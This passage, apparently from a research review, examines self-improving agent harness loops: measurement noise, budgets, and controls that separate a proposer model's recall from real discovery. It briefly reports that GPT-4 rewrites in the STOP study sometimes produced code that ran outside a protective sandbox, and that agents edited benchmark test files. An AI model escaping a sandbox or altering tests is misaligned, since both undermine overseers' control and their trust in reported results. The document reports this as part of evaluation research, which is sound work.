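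In Evo-Bench, Huang and colleagues did not run the loop from the human-engineered harnesses. Like AIDE², Evo-Bench therefore compares a weak start after search with a strong start before search. It shows that search can remove most of a large gap caused by a missing tool, but it does not show where a strong start would have ended after search.

### Runs that differ without a different start

Endpoints can also differ widely when the starting harness is the same. Srikanth and colleagues ran their full AIDE² procedure three times from the same agent, and the runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites. Counts at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if all three runs had the same underlying rate of success, so a similar spread across three different starting harnesses would be weak evidence that the harnesses caused it. The number of accepted rewrites also doesn't measure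 the final agent's performance, since two large improvements can add more than seven small ones.

Noise builds up within a run because each step edits the last accepted rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one false acceptance can derail the rest of the search. Two runs can therefore differ by more than the error in any single grade.

The number of search tasks can matter as much as the starting harness. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*, varied the number from 40 to 200 on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a benchmark of software engineering problems. With an existing improvement loop called AHE, the final harness scored 63.0% when the pool had 80 tasks. With 200 tasks it scored 57.7%, the same as the unedited starting harness, even though the loop's budget had grown in proportion to the number of tasks.

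Liu and colleagues think the proposer did worse because it received too many noisy or repetitive lessons at once. They tested this by editing the same harness with lessons from different attempts. The harness scored 5.4 points higher with lessons from the 40 tasks that a language model judged most useful than with lessons from the 40 it judged least useful, and 3.4 points higher than with lessons from all 160.

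The paper's own method, Successive Scale Racing, writes several candidates from different amounts of evidence and tests them on successive batches of tasks, dropping the weakest as it goes. Its scores rose from 64.3% with 40 tasks to 68.3% with 200, so a larger pool is not harmful in itself. With 200 tasks, a researcher using AHE would have found that search did nothing for this starting harness, while one using Successive Scale Racing would have found a gain of more than ten points.

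It is hard to judge how much chance affected these figures. Liu and colleagues first describe the results for different pool sizes as averages over three runs, but later say that their controlled analyses used one run per condition. In their main comparison, with three runs per condition, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.3 to 1.0 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. If run scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.5 points is compatible with a true one of 3.

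Choices unrelated to the starting harness also changed final scores by several points. The first two rows below come from Lin and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues.

| What differed | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer: Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | 70.1% | 4.3 |
| Proposer sees the search questions and videos, or only the outcomes | 65.4% | 66.9% | 1.5 |
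| AHE with 200 tasks or with 80 | 57.7% | 63.0% | 5.3 |
| Successive Scale Racing with a budget of 800 task attempts or 4,000 | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.7 |

For comparison, the expert harness in Lin and colleagues' test of a stronger start began 4.0 points ahead. A difference of that size between two papers is therefore weak evidence about their starting harnesses unless both used the same proposer, tasks and budget.

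### Finding no difference and showing that there is none

Similar final scores don't prove that runs from two different starts converged, because a small experiment will often show no clear difference even when there is one.

Srikanth and colleagues' "ignition test" supports neither conclusion. It tested whether AIDE₄₇, an agent that AIDE² had improved, was also a better proposer than the human-engineered agent. Each proposer made three runs of 50 steps, and every run started from AIDE₄₇. The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as proposer and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. The runs with AIDE₄₇ as proposer reached roughly their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and don't claim that either proposer was better or that AIDE₄₇ learned faster.

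Showing that two averages are equivalent requires a different test. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They must then rule out a difference beyond that margin in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

The ignition test can use a margin of 0.02, about a quarter of what the main AIDE² run gained in eight days. The observed difference is −0.002. With three runs per proposer and a standard deviation s between runs, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/3), and the 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors on each side of the observed difference.

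| Assumed standard deviation between runs | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.019 to 0.015 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.02 | −0.037 to 0.033 | No |

Both rows have the same two averages, so we cannot tell from the closeness of those averages whether the starting gap really closed. That depends on how much the runs vary, which is uncertain with only three runs.

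For starting harnesses, the margin can be a share of the starting gap. For example, a weak start could count as having caught up if less than 20% of the gap remains. With a starting gap of 30 points, the experiment has to rule out a remaining difference of 6 points, which is feasible. With a gap of 4 points, it has to rule out a difference of 0.8 points, which would take very precise measurements. Convergence is much easier to demonstrate when the starts are far apart. Showing that a weak start catches up also takes only the half of the equivalence test that rules out its finishing behind by more than the margin, because the claim would still be true if it finished ahead.

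### What counts as an equal budget

If one harness costs more to run, two agents that take the same number of steps spend different amounts. In the invented example from the first section, the strong start scored 0.70 after 10 steps and the weak start scored 0.58. The weak start reached 0.70 after 30 steps. If each step from the strong start costs three times as much, its 10 steps cost the same as the weak start's 30, so the 12-point gap at 10 steps disappears when both have spent that amount.

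In Evo-Bench, every proposer had the same limits of 20 iterations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, but the cost of running the proposer ranged from less than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro to more than $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some proposers also stopped early, so the amount of search differed between runs. Plotting the held-out score against money spent would let readers compare two starting scaffolds at any budget.

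The finished harness also uses computation when it runs. Lin and colleagues found that their improved loop, VHarness-SRSI, beat their standard one by an average of 3.4 points across four benchmarks. But on Video-MME, its harnesses showed the model 106 frames per question, compared with 55 for the standard loop's. They repeated the comparison using only candidates that stayed within the standard loop's average number of frames, and chose the best of these by search score. This halved the advantage to 1.7 points. The limit did not cover tool calls, which on Video-MME had averaged 19 per question for the new loop's original harnesses and fewer than 2 for the standard loop's. Some of the remaining advantage may therefore also come from extra computation.

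AIDE² gives each agent a fixed sum of money per task to cover both the model's tokens and running its code. An agent with wasteful prompts therefore gets fewer attempts at a solution. This means efficiency affects the score, and an expensive starting harness can't look better just because it spends more.

Human work is the hardest part of the budget to count. An expert harness contains the results of an earlier search, in which engineers tried ideas and discarded most of them, as Weco AI's did for two years. A team that can download a good harness for free should leave that work out of the budget, but one that wants to know whether search can replace engineers should count it, or give the weak start extra steps to make up for it. One way to measure the head start is to count the iterations that Lin and colleagues' simple starts needed to match the unedited expert harness.

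Even a start that looks empty may contain a lot of earlier work. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, every loop began with no added instructions or scripts, but it ran on Codex or Claude Code with their standard tools, so every run included the engineering already in those products. The "initial harness" that scored 57.7% was therefore a commercial coding agent.

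## Why comparing endpoints cannot tell rediscovery from recall

Suppose researchers solved all of these measurement problems by running the loop many times from a weak and a strong starting harness, giving both the same budget, and comparing the endpoints on held-out tasks. If they showed that the endpoints were equivalent, they would know that the weak start had caught up, but not whether the loop had rediscovered the missing parts or the proposer had written them from memory.

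A loop that works out techniques from the evidence in its run might go on to find unpublished ones, whereas one that depends on the proposer's memory may slow down once it has tried what is in the literature.

### Why the appearance of a technique is weak evidence

The problem arises in a few steps:

1. The strong starting harness contains a technique that the weak one lacks, such as a rule for when to stop refining one solution and try another.
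2. During a run from the weak harness, the proposer adds the technique. The loop keeps it, and the run reaches the strong harness's endpoint.
3. The technique is public. Papers and open-source code describe it, so the proposer may have met it in training.
4. If the proposer recalls the technique, it should appear in the run. If the loop rediscovers it from evidence, without relying on training, it should also appear.
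5. Its appearance is therefore little evidence for either explanation.

The endpoint is even less informative than the code, because a harness's score doesn't depend on how the proposer came to write it. Two runs that end with identical code have the same expected score, even if one proposer recalled all of it and the other worked it out.

Repeating the experiment doesn't help. Let q be the chance that a proposal contains the technique because the proposer remembers it, and d the chance that it does so because the proposer worked it out from the run. If these routes don't overlap and proposals are independent, the chance that the technique appears at least once in N proposals is

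1 − (1 − q − d)ᴺ

The result depends only on the sum q + d. A combined rate of 5% could come entirely from memory, entirely from discovery or from any mixture of the two, and even unlimited runs would measure the sum exactly without revealing the split.

### How much memory alone can produce

Setting d to zero shows what recall could do by itself. The table uses 99 proposals, the number in the main AIDE² run.

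| Chance of recall per proposal | Chance of appearing in 99 proposals | Proposals needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 693 |

A technique that the proposer recalls only one time in twenty is still almost certain to appear, with a probability of 0.994. Even if rediscovery guaranteed its appearance, seeing it would favour rediscovery over recall by a factor of only 1/0.994, or about 1.006. That factor is at most 1.6 when the recall rate is 1%, and at most about 11 when it is 0.1%. Seeing a technique is therefore good evidence of rediscovery only if the recall rate is very low, and comparing endpoints doesn't measure that rate.

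Late arrival is also weak evidence of rediscovery, even when a technique first appears after dozens of failures that the proposer could have learned from. If a proposer has a 1% chance of recalling the technique on each proposal, the technique will first appear at proposal 69 or later in about half of all runs.

The proposer could also recall several missing techniques in a single run. If the weak harness lacks five techniques and the proposer recalls each in 5% of proposals, all five will appear in about 97% of runs of 100 proposals. If it recalls each in only 1% of proposals, all five will appear in about 10% of those runs.

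The loop then keeps a technique if the score improves, though noise can hide a real improvement. If the loop accepts a useful version half the time, a technique with a 5% recall rate still enters the harness in about 92% of runs, and one with a 1% recall rate enters in about 39%.

Real proposals are not independent, because the proposer reads earlier versions and may have strong habits, such as the repeated program edits that Gurkan and colleagues found. Suppose half of all runs have a 10% chance of recall per proposal and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but the technique will appear in only about half of the runs. Evidence from the run can also change the recall rate. A log full of crashes makes the proposer more likely to write a standard remedy for crashes, and that edit depends on both memory and evidence.

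### What a run can add to an old idea

Besides recall and rediscovery, a loop can use known ideas in two common ways. The table separates the four processes, though a single edit may involve several of them.

| Process | Source of the idea | Contribution of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a technique | Training | An occasion to use it |
| Learning that a technique suits the task | Training | Evidence that it works here, and with which settings |
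| Combining known parts | Training, for each part | Evidence that the combination works |
| Inventing a technique | Reasoning from the run | The idea itself |

Rediscovery is invention that arrives at something people already know.

Learning that a technique suits the task is useful even when the technique is old. An engineer who knows fifty published search policies still has to find out which one works with a particular model, set of tasks and budget. In the 5G experiment, for example, the model often already had the right kind of rule, but it needed testing to find a threshold that worked. Such learning is evidence that a loop can save engineers work, but much weaker evidence that it can go beyond published ideas.

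### Old and new elements in the AIDE² agent

The search policy in AIDE₈₅, the final agent of the main AIDE² run, shows how these processes mix. It replaces AIDE₀'s greedy search with one that treats the choice among five drafting strategies as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler dividing plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each solution is labeled with one strategy, such as "conservative" or "ensemble", and its descendants inherit the label. At each step, the agent picks a strategy and improves the best solution with that label.

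For 70% of steps, the agent picks the strategy with UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. In its standard form, UCB1 chooses the option j with the highest value of

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where x̄ⱼ is the option's average reward so far, nⱼ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and n is the total number of tries. The second term gives a bonus to options that the agent has neglected. In the remaining steps, the agent draws a strategy at random, favouring those with high best scores.

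The proposer almost certainly recalled UCB1. A run's logs could show that greedy search gets stuck, but they give no reason to put a logarithm under a square root. That term comes from a mathematical analysis that many textbooks repeat. The proposer may still have decided to replace greedy search because of the logs. Applying the rule to strategy labels and switching strategy every five steps looks like a combination of known parts. Srikanth and colleagues write that AIDE² "discovered" the value of switching when a strategy stops improving, but the finished agent's behaviour doesn't show where the idea came from.

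By the end of a run, AIDE₀'s prompts were 3 to 14 times as long as those of the human-engineered agent, so AIDE₀ lacked a form of compression that the human-engineered agent had. AIDE₈₅ used much shorter prompts than the human-engineered agent. This doesn't settle whether the proposer rediscovered compression or recalled it, because a proposer that remembers the idea of summarising history can apply it more aggressively than the engineers did.

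The patch to one task's faulty scoring script is better evidence that the run contributed something. The proposer could hardly have learned about that fault outside the run, and it described the patch in its notes as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". But the patch keeps one failed test case from stopping the rest, which is a standard programming technique, so the proposer learned from the run where to apply a fix it already knew.

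A technique can also remain in a harness without having any effect. AIDE₈₅ has a rule that should protect it from lucky results by penalising solutions whose scores are far from the median of the top candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, the rule never changed which solution the agent selected. A technique's presence in a finished harness therefore doesn't prove that the loop learned it was useful.

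### Matching proposals to published methods

Srikanth and colleagues also compared rejected proposals from three AIDE² runs with published methods. They list ten representative proposals and give related methods for nine of them. They call these matches conceptual analogues and don't claim that the proposals directly implement the published methods. Four of the ten are:

| Rejected proposal | Related method | Change in grade from the incumbent |
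|---|---|---|
| Separate populations that exchange solutions | Island-model genetic algorithms | −0.021 |
| More exploration where results vary most | UCB-V, another bandit rule | −0.080 |
| Majority votes when submitting an answer | Bagging and self-consistency | −0.031 at best |
| Treating frequent returns to one solution as a sign of overfitting | None found | −0.004 |

The list shows that many of the proposer's ideas were close to known methods, and some matches are quite specific. For instance, island populations with periodic migration and crossover are a distinctive combination from the literature on genetic algorithms, so recall is a likely explanation.

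But we can't tell from the list how often the proposer relied on memory. The literature on search is so large that most sensible ideas resemble something already published. If nine in ten do, we would expect nine in ten of the proposer's ideas to have a match even if it invented all of them from scratch. Srikanth and colleagues chose the examples and looked for analogues afterwards, with no comparison set to show how often an unrelated idea would have a match. The one proposal without an analogue may be new, or it may resemble something they didn't find.

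The rejections are more informative about learning from feedback. The loop never kept an ensemble method, although ensembles are a standard way to improve results. The agent repeatedly noted in its analyses that the extra model calls used up money needed for search. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the scores visible to the agent but failed to beat it on private data. Some of those rejections were probably due to noise. But if the proposer already knew most of these methods, the private grades determined which ones entered the agent.

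### When a measure of rediscovery rewards memory

An experiment on alloy design shows how easily a model's recall can be mistaken for discovery. In *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design*, Peivaste and Belouettar (2026) asked an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash to find alloys with a target crystal structure, either face-centred cubic (FCC), body-centred cubic (BCC) or a mixture of the two. The agent proposed compositions of at least four elements, and a classifier trained on published experiments estimated the probability that each would form the target structure.

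A proposal counted as a rediscovery if the classifier gave it a probability above 80% and its calculated properties were close to those of a published alloy in a held-out set. The classifier was not trained on these alloys, but the language model could have been, because they were published.

The agent's normal instructions included detailed guidance, such as the average share of each element in alloys with a given structure. Peivaste and Belouettar removed this guidance and ran the agent five more times for each target. The rediscovery rate rose for all three targets, although it should have fallen if rediscovery depended on reasoning from the guidance.

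| Target structure | Rediscovery rate with guidance | Rediscovery rate without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | 0.380 | 0.427 |
| BCC | 0.120 | 0.686 |
| Mixture | 0.480 | 0.612 |

Without guidance, the agent mostly proposed variants of well-known alloys. When the target was FCC, 84.6% of its high-probability proposals belonged to the Cantor alloy family, which is based on a mixture of cobalt, chromium, iron, manganese and nickel that researchers have studied since 2004. When the target was the mixed structure, only 39% of its proposals were distinct compositions, compared with 100% for the guided agent. Peivaste and Belouettar conclude that the model resorted to alloys it had memorised, and they acknowledge that their measure rewards proposing such alloys.

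The FCC difference is small enough to be chance. The BCC difference is much larger, even against the guided agent's average of 0.180 over all ten of its runs. But memory may not be the only cause. The guided runs also received short starting hints, including one that suggested alloys of nickel, cobalt, chromium and iron. If the unguided runs kept these hints, some of the concentration on the Cantor family came from the prompt.

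The experiment also tested Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method with no chemical memory, using the same classifier and a list of suitable elements. On average, its best compositions had predicted probabilities above 95%, but its rediscovery rate was 0.001 for FCC and zero for the other targets. Feedback from the classifier was therefore not enough to lead a search to known alloys.

Peivaste and Belouettar attribute the agent's advantage over this method to its use of feedback. That explanation doesn't fit the FCC results well, because the guided agent's proposals averaged above 97% before it had received any feedback. Knowledge from the prompt or from training explains those results better. On BCC, the agent's average rose from about 60% to 88% over 20 queries, so feedback probably helped with that target.

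### Four out of five known techniques

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) counts rediscovered techniques more directly. An agent built on GPT-5.4 edited the training script of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Each run had about 100 five-minute experiments, and the agent kept an edit if the model's error fell. The model was trained on text descriptions of molecules, on protein sequences or on English text.

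Wijaya compared the edits from five molecule runs with five known techniques and counted four as rediscovered: local attention (which limits how far back the model looks), changes to the embedding size, a different balance of depth and width, and gated layers. All four were at least partial matches in every run. Wijaya concludes that the agent arrived at them independently, without molecule-specific prompting.

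Several details weaken this conclusion. The agent's instructions encouraged it to explore attention patterns, embedding structure, activation functions and the balance of depth and width, which covers most of the list. The starting script already used local attention, with a short window in three of every four layers, and the best molecule designs tended to switch to full attention.

The list of five techniques also changed between Wijaya's description of the method, which includes regularisation for small datasets, and the results, which have gated layers instead. The paper reports three matches on the original list. A technique counted as matched if a single accepted experiment used it, which is lenient for a run with about 100 attempts. Three of the five techniques also appeared in every English run, so the agent was probably applying general knowledge of transformers. Wijaya did not test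 what GPT-5.4 already knew, and gated layers had been in the literature for years.

The study is more useful for showing whether the techniques an agent finds improve its results. In another condition, the agent could change only numerical settings such as learning rates. On molecules, this restricted agent reached an average best error of 0.581, and the agent that could also change the architecture reached 0.586 (lower is better). Finding known architectural techniques therefore gave no overall advantage on molecules. On English text, the agent that could change the architecture did better, at 1.123 against 1.147.

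### Two models that reach the same score

Agreement between different models might seem to be better evidence of discovery, since two models are less likely to happen to remember the same thing. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reports such agreement on legal work. Its loop edits the procedures, tools and reference material that an agent uses to draft legal documents. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each started with none of these and improved their own harness for ten steps on the same ten difficult tasks. Their final scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. GPT-5.4-mini's score had risen from 45.3% to 55.8%.

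Geng and Liu take this as evidence that the loop accumulates a transferable harness, but two other things could also explain the agreement. One is that the tasks constrain both runs. In a wider analysis of the same benchmark, agents often left out facts, figures and dates from the source documents, so any useful harness would probably add checks for these. The other is shared training data. Both models have probably read about the checklists and deadline calendars law firms use, and could write similar tools from memory.

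Chance is also a plausible explanation for the close final scores, since each model was run only once. Geng and Liu report that candidate scores moved by several points between adjacent steps. If the difference between two final scores has a standard deviation of three points, two equally good runs will finish within 0.4 points of each other about 11% of the time. The loop also chose each model's best harness by its score on the same ten tasks, so the final scores partly reflect luck.

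The two models don't always perform alike. When Geng and Liu used their full Parthenon harness on all 1,251 tasks in the benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini scored 82.0% and Haiku 77.8%, though that harness was different from the ones the models had built on the ten tasks. Even if two harnesses scored exactly the same, that would not show that they contained the same techniques.

### Knowing a technique and making it work

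The best reply to the recall argument is that the proposer still has to get a remembered technique working by fitting it to the existing code, choosing its settings and repairing whatever it breaks. A loop that does this has achieved something, even if every idea came from a textbook.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this gap by giving agents the idea in advance. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which people had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the 19 tasks, an agent gets the training script behind one record and must match the next. Some versions also include pseudocode, a written description or a short paper explaining the improvement.

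The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

(tᵢ − t′ᵢ₊₁) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁)

Here tᵢ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, tᵢ₊₁ is the training time of the next human record, and t′ᵢ₊₁ is the time the agent achieves. If the starting record is ten minutes and the next human record is eight, an agent that reaches nine minutes scores 0.5.

The agents struggled to recover these speedups even with detailed hints, which is good evidence that in 2025 an agent could know what to do and still fail to implement it. The results are poor evidence of how large that gap is now, because newer models have long since overtaken those tested, which included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Wijaya's study, GPT-5.4 added gated layers in all five molecule runs, which suggests that some standard changes are now easy to implement, although many of the speedrun's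 improvements were harder.

AIDE² provides more recent evidence that a working implementation can help more than a stronger model. At a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm contests, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 with AIDE₀ scored 1796, a difference of about two standard errors. Fable 5 probably knew about bandit rules and summarising history, but AIDE₀ didn't use either. Srikanth and colleagues note that 48 of AIDE₀'s ALE-Bench runs at this budget ended early because their prompts grew too long, so part of the difference may come from that defect.

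If a technique is hard to implement, recall is less likely to produce a working version, but that difficulty doesn't reveal where the idea came from. If only one attempt in five produces working code, a technique with a 5% recall rate appears in working form in 1% of proposals, and its chance of appearing at least once in 99 proposals falls from 99.4% to 63%. But an idea that the proposer worked out from the run is just as hard to implement. If r is the chance of a working implementation, the total rate becomes r(q + d), and the split between q and d is still unknown. The loop deserves credit for making the technique work whether or not the proposer remembered it.

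## Controls that separate discovery from prior knowledge

The end result of a run doesn't show whether the proposer already knew a technique or worked it out from feedback during the run. To tell these apart, an experiment has to vary either the feedback or the prior knowledge while holding the other fixed. It can withhold or scramble the feedback so that the proposer can't learn from it, or limit prior knowledge by using a different proposer, a newer technique or an invented task.

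### Asking for the best harness without feedback

Researchers give the proposer the starting harness, the task description and the loop's usual instructions, but no scores, execution records or earlier versions. They ask it to write the best harness it can, and repeat the request many times in separate conversations. Then they count how many harnesses contain each technique that the real loop added, and score a random sample of the harnesses on held-out tasks.

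The counting is cheap because it doesn't require running the agents, which is the expensive part of a loop. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same improvement loop to bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages with three models. Recorded spending across all the experiments was $3,667 on running the agents and $256 on analysing failures and writing edits.

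If a technique is common in these harnesses, memory is enough to explain its appearance in the loop. The run probably contributed something if the technique never appears in them, but confirming its absence takes a large sample. Zero appearances in 400 harnesses are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, and at that rate a loop with 99 proposals would have an even chance of producing the technique from memory. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 5,800 harnesses without a single appearance.

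If a typical harness written without feedback scores as well on held-out tasks as the loop's final harness, the run added nothing measurable. Researchers shouldn't pick the best of these no-feedback harnesses by search score for this comparison, because that choice is itself feedback. It is useful as an extra condition, though, to measure how much selection can achieve when the proposer receives no feedback.

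The baseline's main weakness is that it misses techniques the proposer already knows but suggests only after seeing a relevant log. One remedy is to add a sentence describing the fault, such as "some attempts end because the prompt grows too long", and check whether the proposer suggests the technique without further evidence.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, came close to running this baseline. Their system starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs, then applies that program to itself. In a safety test, they drew 10,000 independent rewrites of the starting program from GPT-4 and found code that would run outside a protective sandbox in 0.42% of them. At that rate, about a third of runs with 99 proposals would contain at least one case. Counting search techniques in the same rewrites would have measured how often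 GPT-4 produces them from prior knowledge.

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports that a capable model can adapt written skills for weaker models without seeing any execution records. The model followed a fixed guide to four ways skills fail, which the researchers had worked out beforehand. The result therefore shows that the model did not need a run of its own, but not that it could have succeeded without the lessons from earlier runs in the guide.

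### Feedback that carries no useful information

Shuffled feedback gives the proposer logs and scores in the usual format and quantity, but from other versions of the harness. This keeps the prompt length and reminders that would be lost by removing feedback altogether. The loop still uses the true scores to decide which edits to keep, so any difference from a normal run comes from what the proposer reads.

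If the proposer writes the same techniques equally often with shuffled feedback, it isn't relying on the connection between particular edits and their results. If it writes useful techniques less often, that may be because correct feedback helps or because false feedback does harm. Runs without feedback can separate these explanations, since a proposer that does worse with shuffled feedback than with none has been misled by it.

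Logs are hard to make uninformative. A log from another version of the harness still shows which commands are slow and which files the tasks need. Using logs from unrelated tasks would remove that information, but the proposer may ignore these logs if it notices that they mention tools its harness doesn't have. Researchers could instead keep the original logs and shuffle only the pass and fail labels, but the outcome is often obvious from the log itself.

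Liu and colleagues' comparison of more and less useful lessons is similar to this control but milder, since all the lessons were genuine. Yang, Yang and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence, because the agents' mistakes differed between settings. One common mistake was to edit test files. The benchmark adds its own tests to the agent's work, so these edits caused a conflict and a correct fix scored zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash responded by adding a rule against editing tests to the harnesses they wrote. GPT-5-mini rarely made the mistake, and its harnesses contained no such rule.

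Across the 24 combinations of language and model, the gain from editing also correlated with how often the starting agent made such mistakes or submitted code that broke the build (r = 0.81). This suggests that the proposers responded to the logs. But in each combination the same model solved the tasks and wrote the edits, so GPT-5-mini may have different habits as a proposer. Giving it the logs of an agent that does edit test files would show which explanation is right.

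Their loop also allows a finer measure, because the proposer lists the tasks it expects each edit to fix. If the proposer learns from the logs, its predictions should be more accurate with real logs than with shuffled ones. But the predictions may be poor in both cases. In one C++ run, the first edit raised the search score from 10.0% to 62.5%, yet the loop's own evaluation recorded one predicted fix as confirmed and four as missed.

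### Removing one component from a strong harness

Researchers take a harness that works well, remove one component, and check that the score falls. They then run the loop several times from the reduced harness and record whether the component returns, at which proposal, and whether the loop keeps it. This also directly tests whether a weak start can catch up, because the researchers already know which component is missing and how much it adds to the score.

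If a component is removed from the starting harness and returns in every run, the starting harness does not have to include it, at least with that proposer and budget. To learn whether feedback brought the component back, researchers need to know how often the proposer writes it in the no-feedback baseline. Suppose it appears in 1% of those harnesses. Prior knowledge alone should then produce it at least once in about 40% of runs with 50 proposals, or 8 runs out of 20. If it appears in 17 of 20, something in the run made it more likely.

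When a component appears gives some evidence of why the proposer added it. A component added out of habit could appear at any step, while one added in response to evidence should appear soon after the failures it prevents. Running the same reduced harness on tasks where the component is useless would show how often the proposer adds it anyway.

The component has to be removed completely. If it was a verifier, a leftover comment, variable name or instruction that mentions it can reveal to the proposer that the harness once had one. If the strong harness is public, the proposer may even reproduce the missing code from its training data. The component can also return in a different form, such as a prompt that tells the agent to run the tests instead of code that runs them automatically. Researchers should therefore define the component by what it does, and decide before the runs what will count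 as its return.

If the loop doesn't restore a removed component, that result is ambiguous too, because the loop may do better without it. Yang, Yang and colleagues noticed that their loop almost never wrote new tools, so they supplied one that detects duplicated code. The loop started at 11.1% in both cases, then rose to 22.2% without the tool and fell to 9.3% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, but from the logs, it appears that the tool took up steps the agent could have spent on more useful work.

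Most studies that start from a reduced harness remove many things at once. Srikanth and colleagues pared down AIDE this way. Yang, Yang and colleagues began with one shell tool and no advice about tests, builds or checking work. They reason that any such advice in a finished harness must come from the agents' attempts, since the starting harness had none. But it could also come from the proposer's training.

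### Proposers with different knowledge

In a proposer swap, researchers change only the proposer, the model that writes the edits, and keep the starting harness, the loop and the task-solving model fixed. If a proposer that doesn't know a technique still adds it, recall cannot be the explanation. If only the proposer that knows the technique adds it, recall is the likely source. It is difficult to find two proposers that differ in knowledge but not in skill.

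Yang, Yang and colleagues ran a three-proposer test on Go tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solving the tasks throughout.

| Proposer | Held-out score | Gain over the starting harness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 18.5% | |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 34.2% | 15.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.3% | 14.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.6% | 17.1 points |

The 20-billion-parameter model produced nearly as large a gain as the much stronger Claude model. Yang, Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the structure of the loop, not from a stronger proposer's extra knowledge or reasoning.

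The test is good evidence against the explanation that a frontier model supplies expertise a smaller model lacks, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from knowledge that all three models share. The finished harnesses mostly contain instructions to leave test files alone, keep changes small, and run the failing test before submitting. This is ordinary software advice, and it almost certainly appeared many times in the training data of a 20-billion-parameter model trained on code.

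The loop's designers also built prior knowledge into it. They gave it a category for changes that break the tests, and the loop passes every proposer advice to address that category with rules about boundaries and verification. Some of what the small model needed may therefore have come from the designers. Running the same three proposers without the loop's categories would show how much.

The results are also too imprecise to show that the proposers are equally good. The paper puts the uncertainty of DeepSeek's gain at 7.5 points, and each proposer had only one run. The Go scores in its main results all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 54, which suggests 18 tasks with three attempts each, although the paper describes 50 held-out tasks per language. If there were 54 attempts, DeepSeek's gain is eight additional successes.

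*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar result. It measured the ability to write useful edits separately from the ability to benefit from them, using seven models as proposers and six as task-solving agents. The tasks covered software bugs, tool use, and work that calls for written skills. Averaged over three agents, the gains from the best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On the skill tasks, the smallest proposer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

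The agents differed much more in how much they benefited. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gains were 19.3 points for Qwen3-235B, 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus already solved 74.2% of the tasks, so it had less to gain. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve but often failed to use the help. On the skill tasks, it loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts and followed the skill's guidance in 14% of those. A small model that both writes the edits and uses them may therefore fail even when the edits are good.

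The experiment may understate the differences between proposers for two reasons. First, two of the three agents in the average gained little on SWE-bench Verified from any proposer, which dilutes any difference in the third agent's results. Second, each task was scored before the proposer could learn from it, so the average includes early tasks that the agent attempted with a barely edited harness.

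In one example, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus wrote skills with the same sequence of steps for a data-processing task. Both skills included a step the agent had previously forgotten, filtering for a particular type of event, and both raised its score from 0.67 to 1.0. Such a specific step probably came from the task or the logs, but the general steps could have come from training that both models share.

A weak proposer's failure is also hard to interpret. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 suggested reasonable search methods, including genetic algorithms, but often implemented them badly. Only 3 of its 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* reports that weak models drifted when they revised skills from execution evidence alone, but kept their gains when they also had the guide.

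A better swap would start by testing whether each candidate proposer already knows the technique. Researchers would ask the models to describe and implement it outside the loop, measure their editing skill on unrelated tasks, and choose two models that differ only in their knowledge of the technique.

### Techniques published after the training cutoff

Researchers can run the loop without internet access and check whether it produces any techniques published after the proposer's training cutoff. A match can't be recall of the publication, because the paper wasn't in the training data. Finding no match is only weak evidence against discovery, since there may be many good techniques and nothing steers the loop toward the published ones.

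Zelikman and colleagues report matches of this kind. They used a version of GPT-4 with training data up to September 2021, and it often proposed beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and expands each of them. They compare this to Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that lets a model explore several lines of reasoning. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms that use a language model to alter and combine programs, and Zelikman and colleagues knew of no similar work published before the cutoff. It also proposed simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, and they knew of no earlier use of it in a harness.

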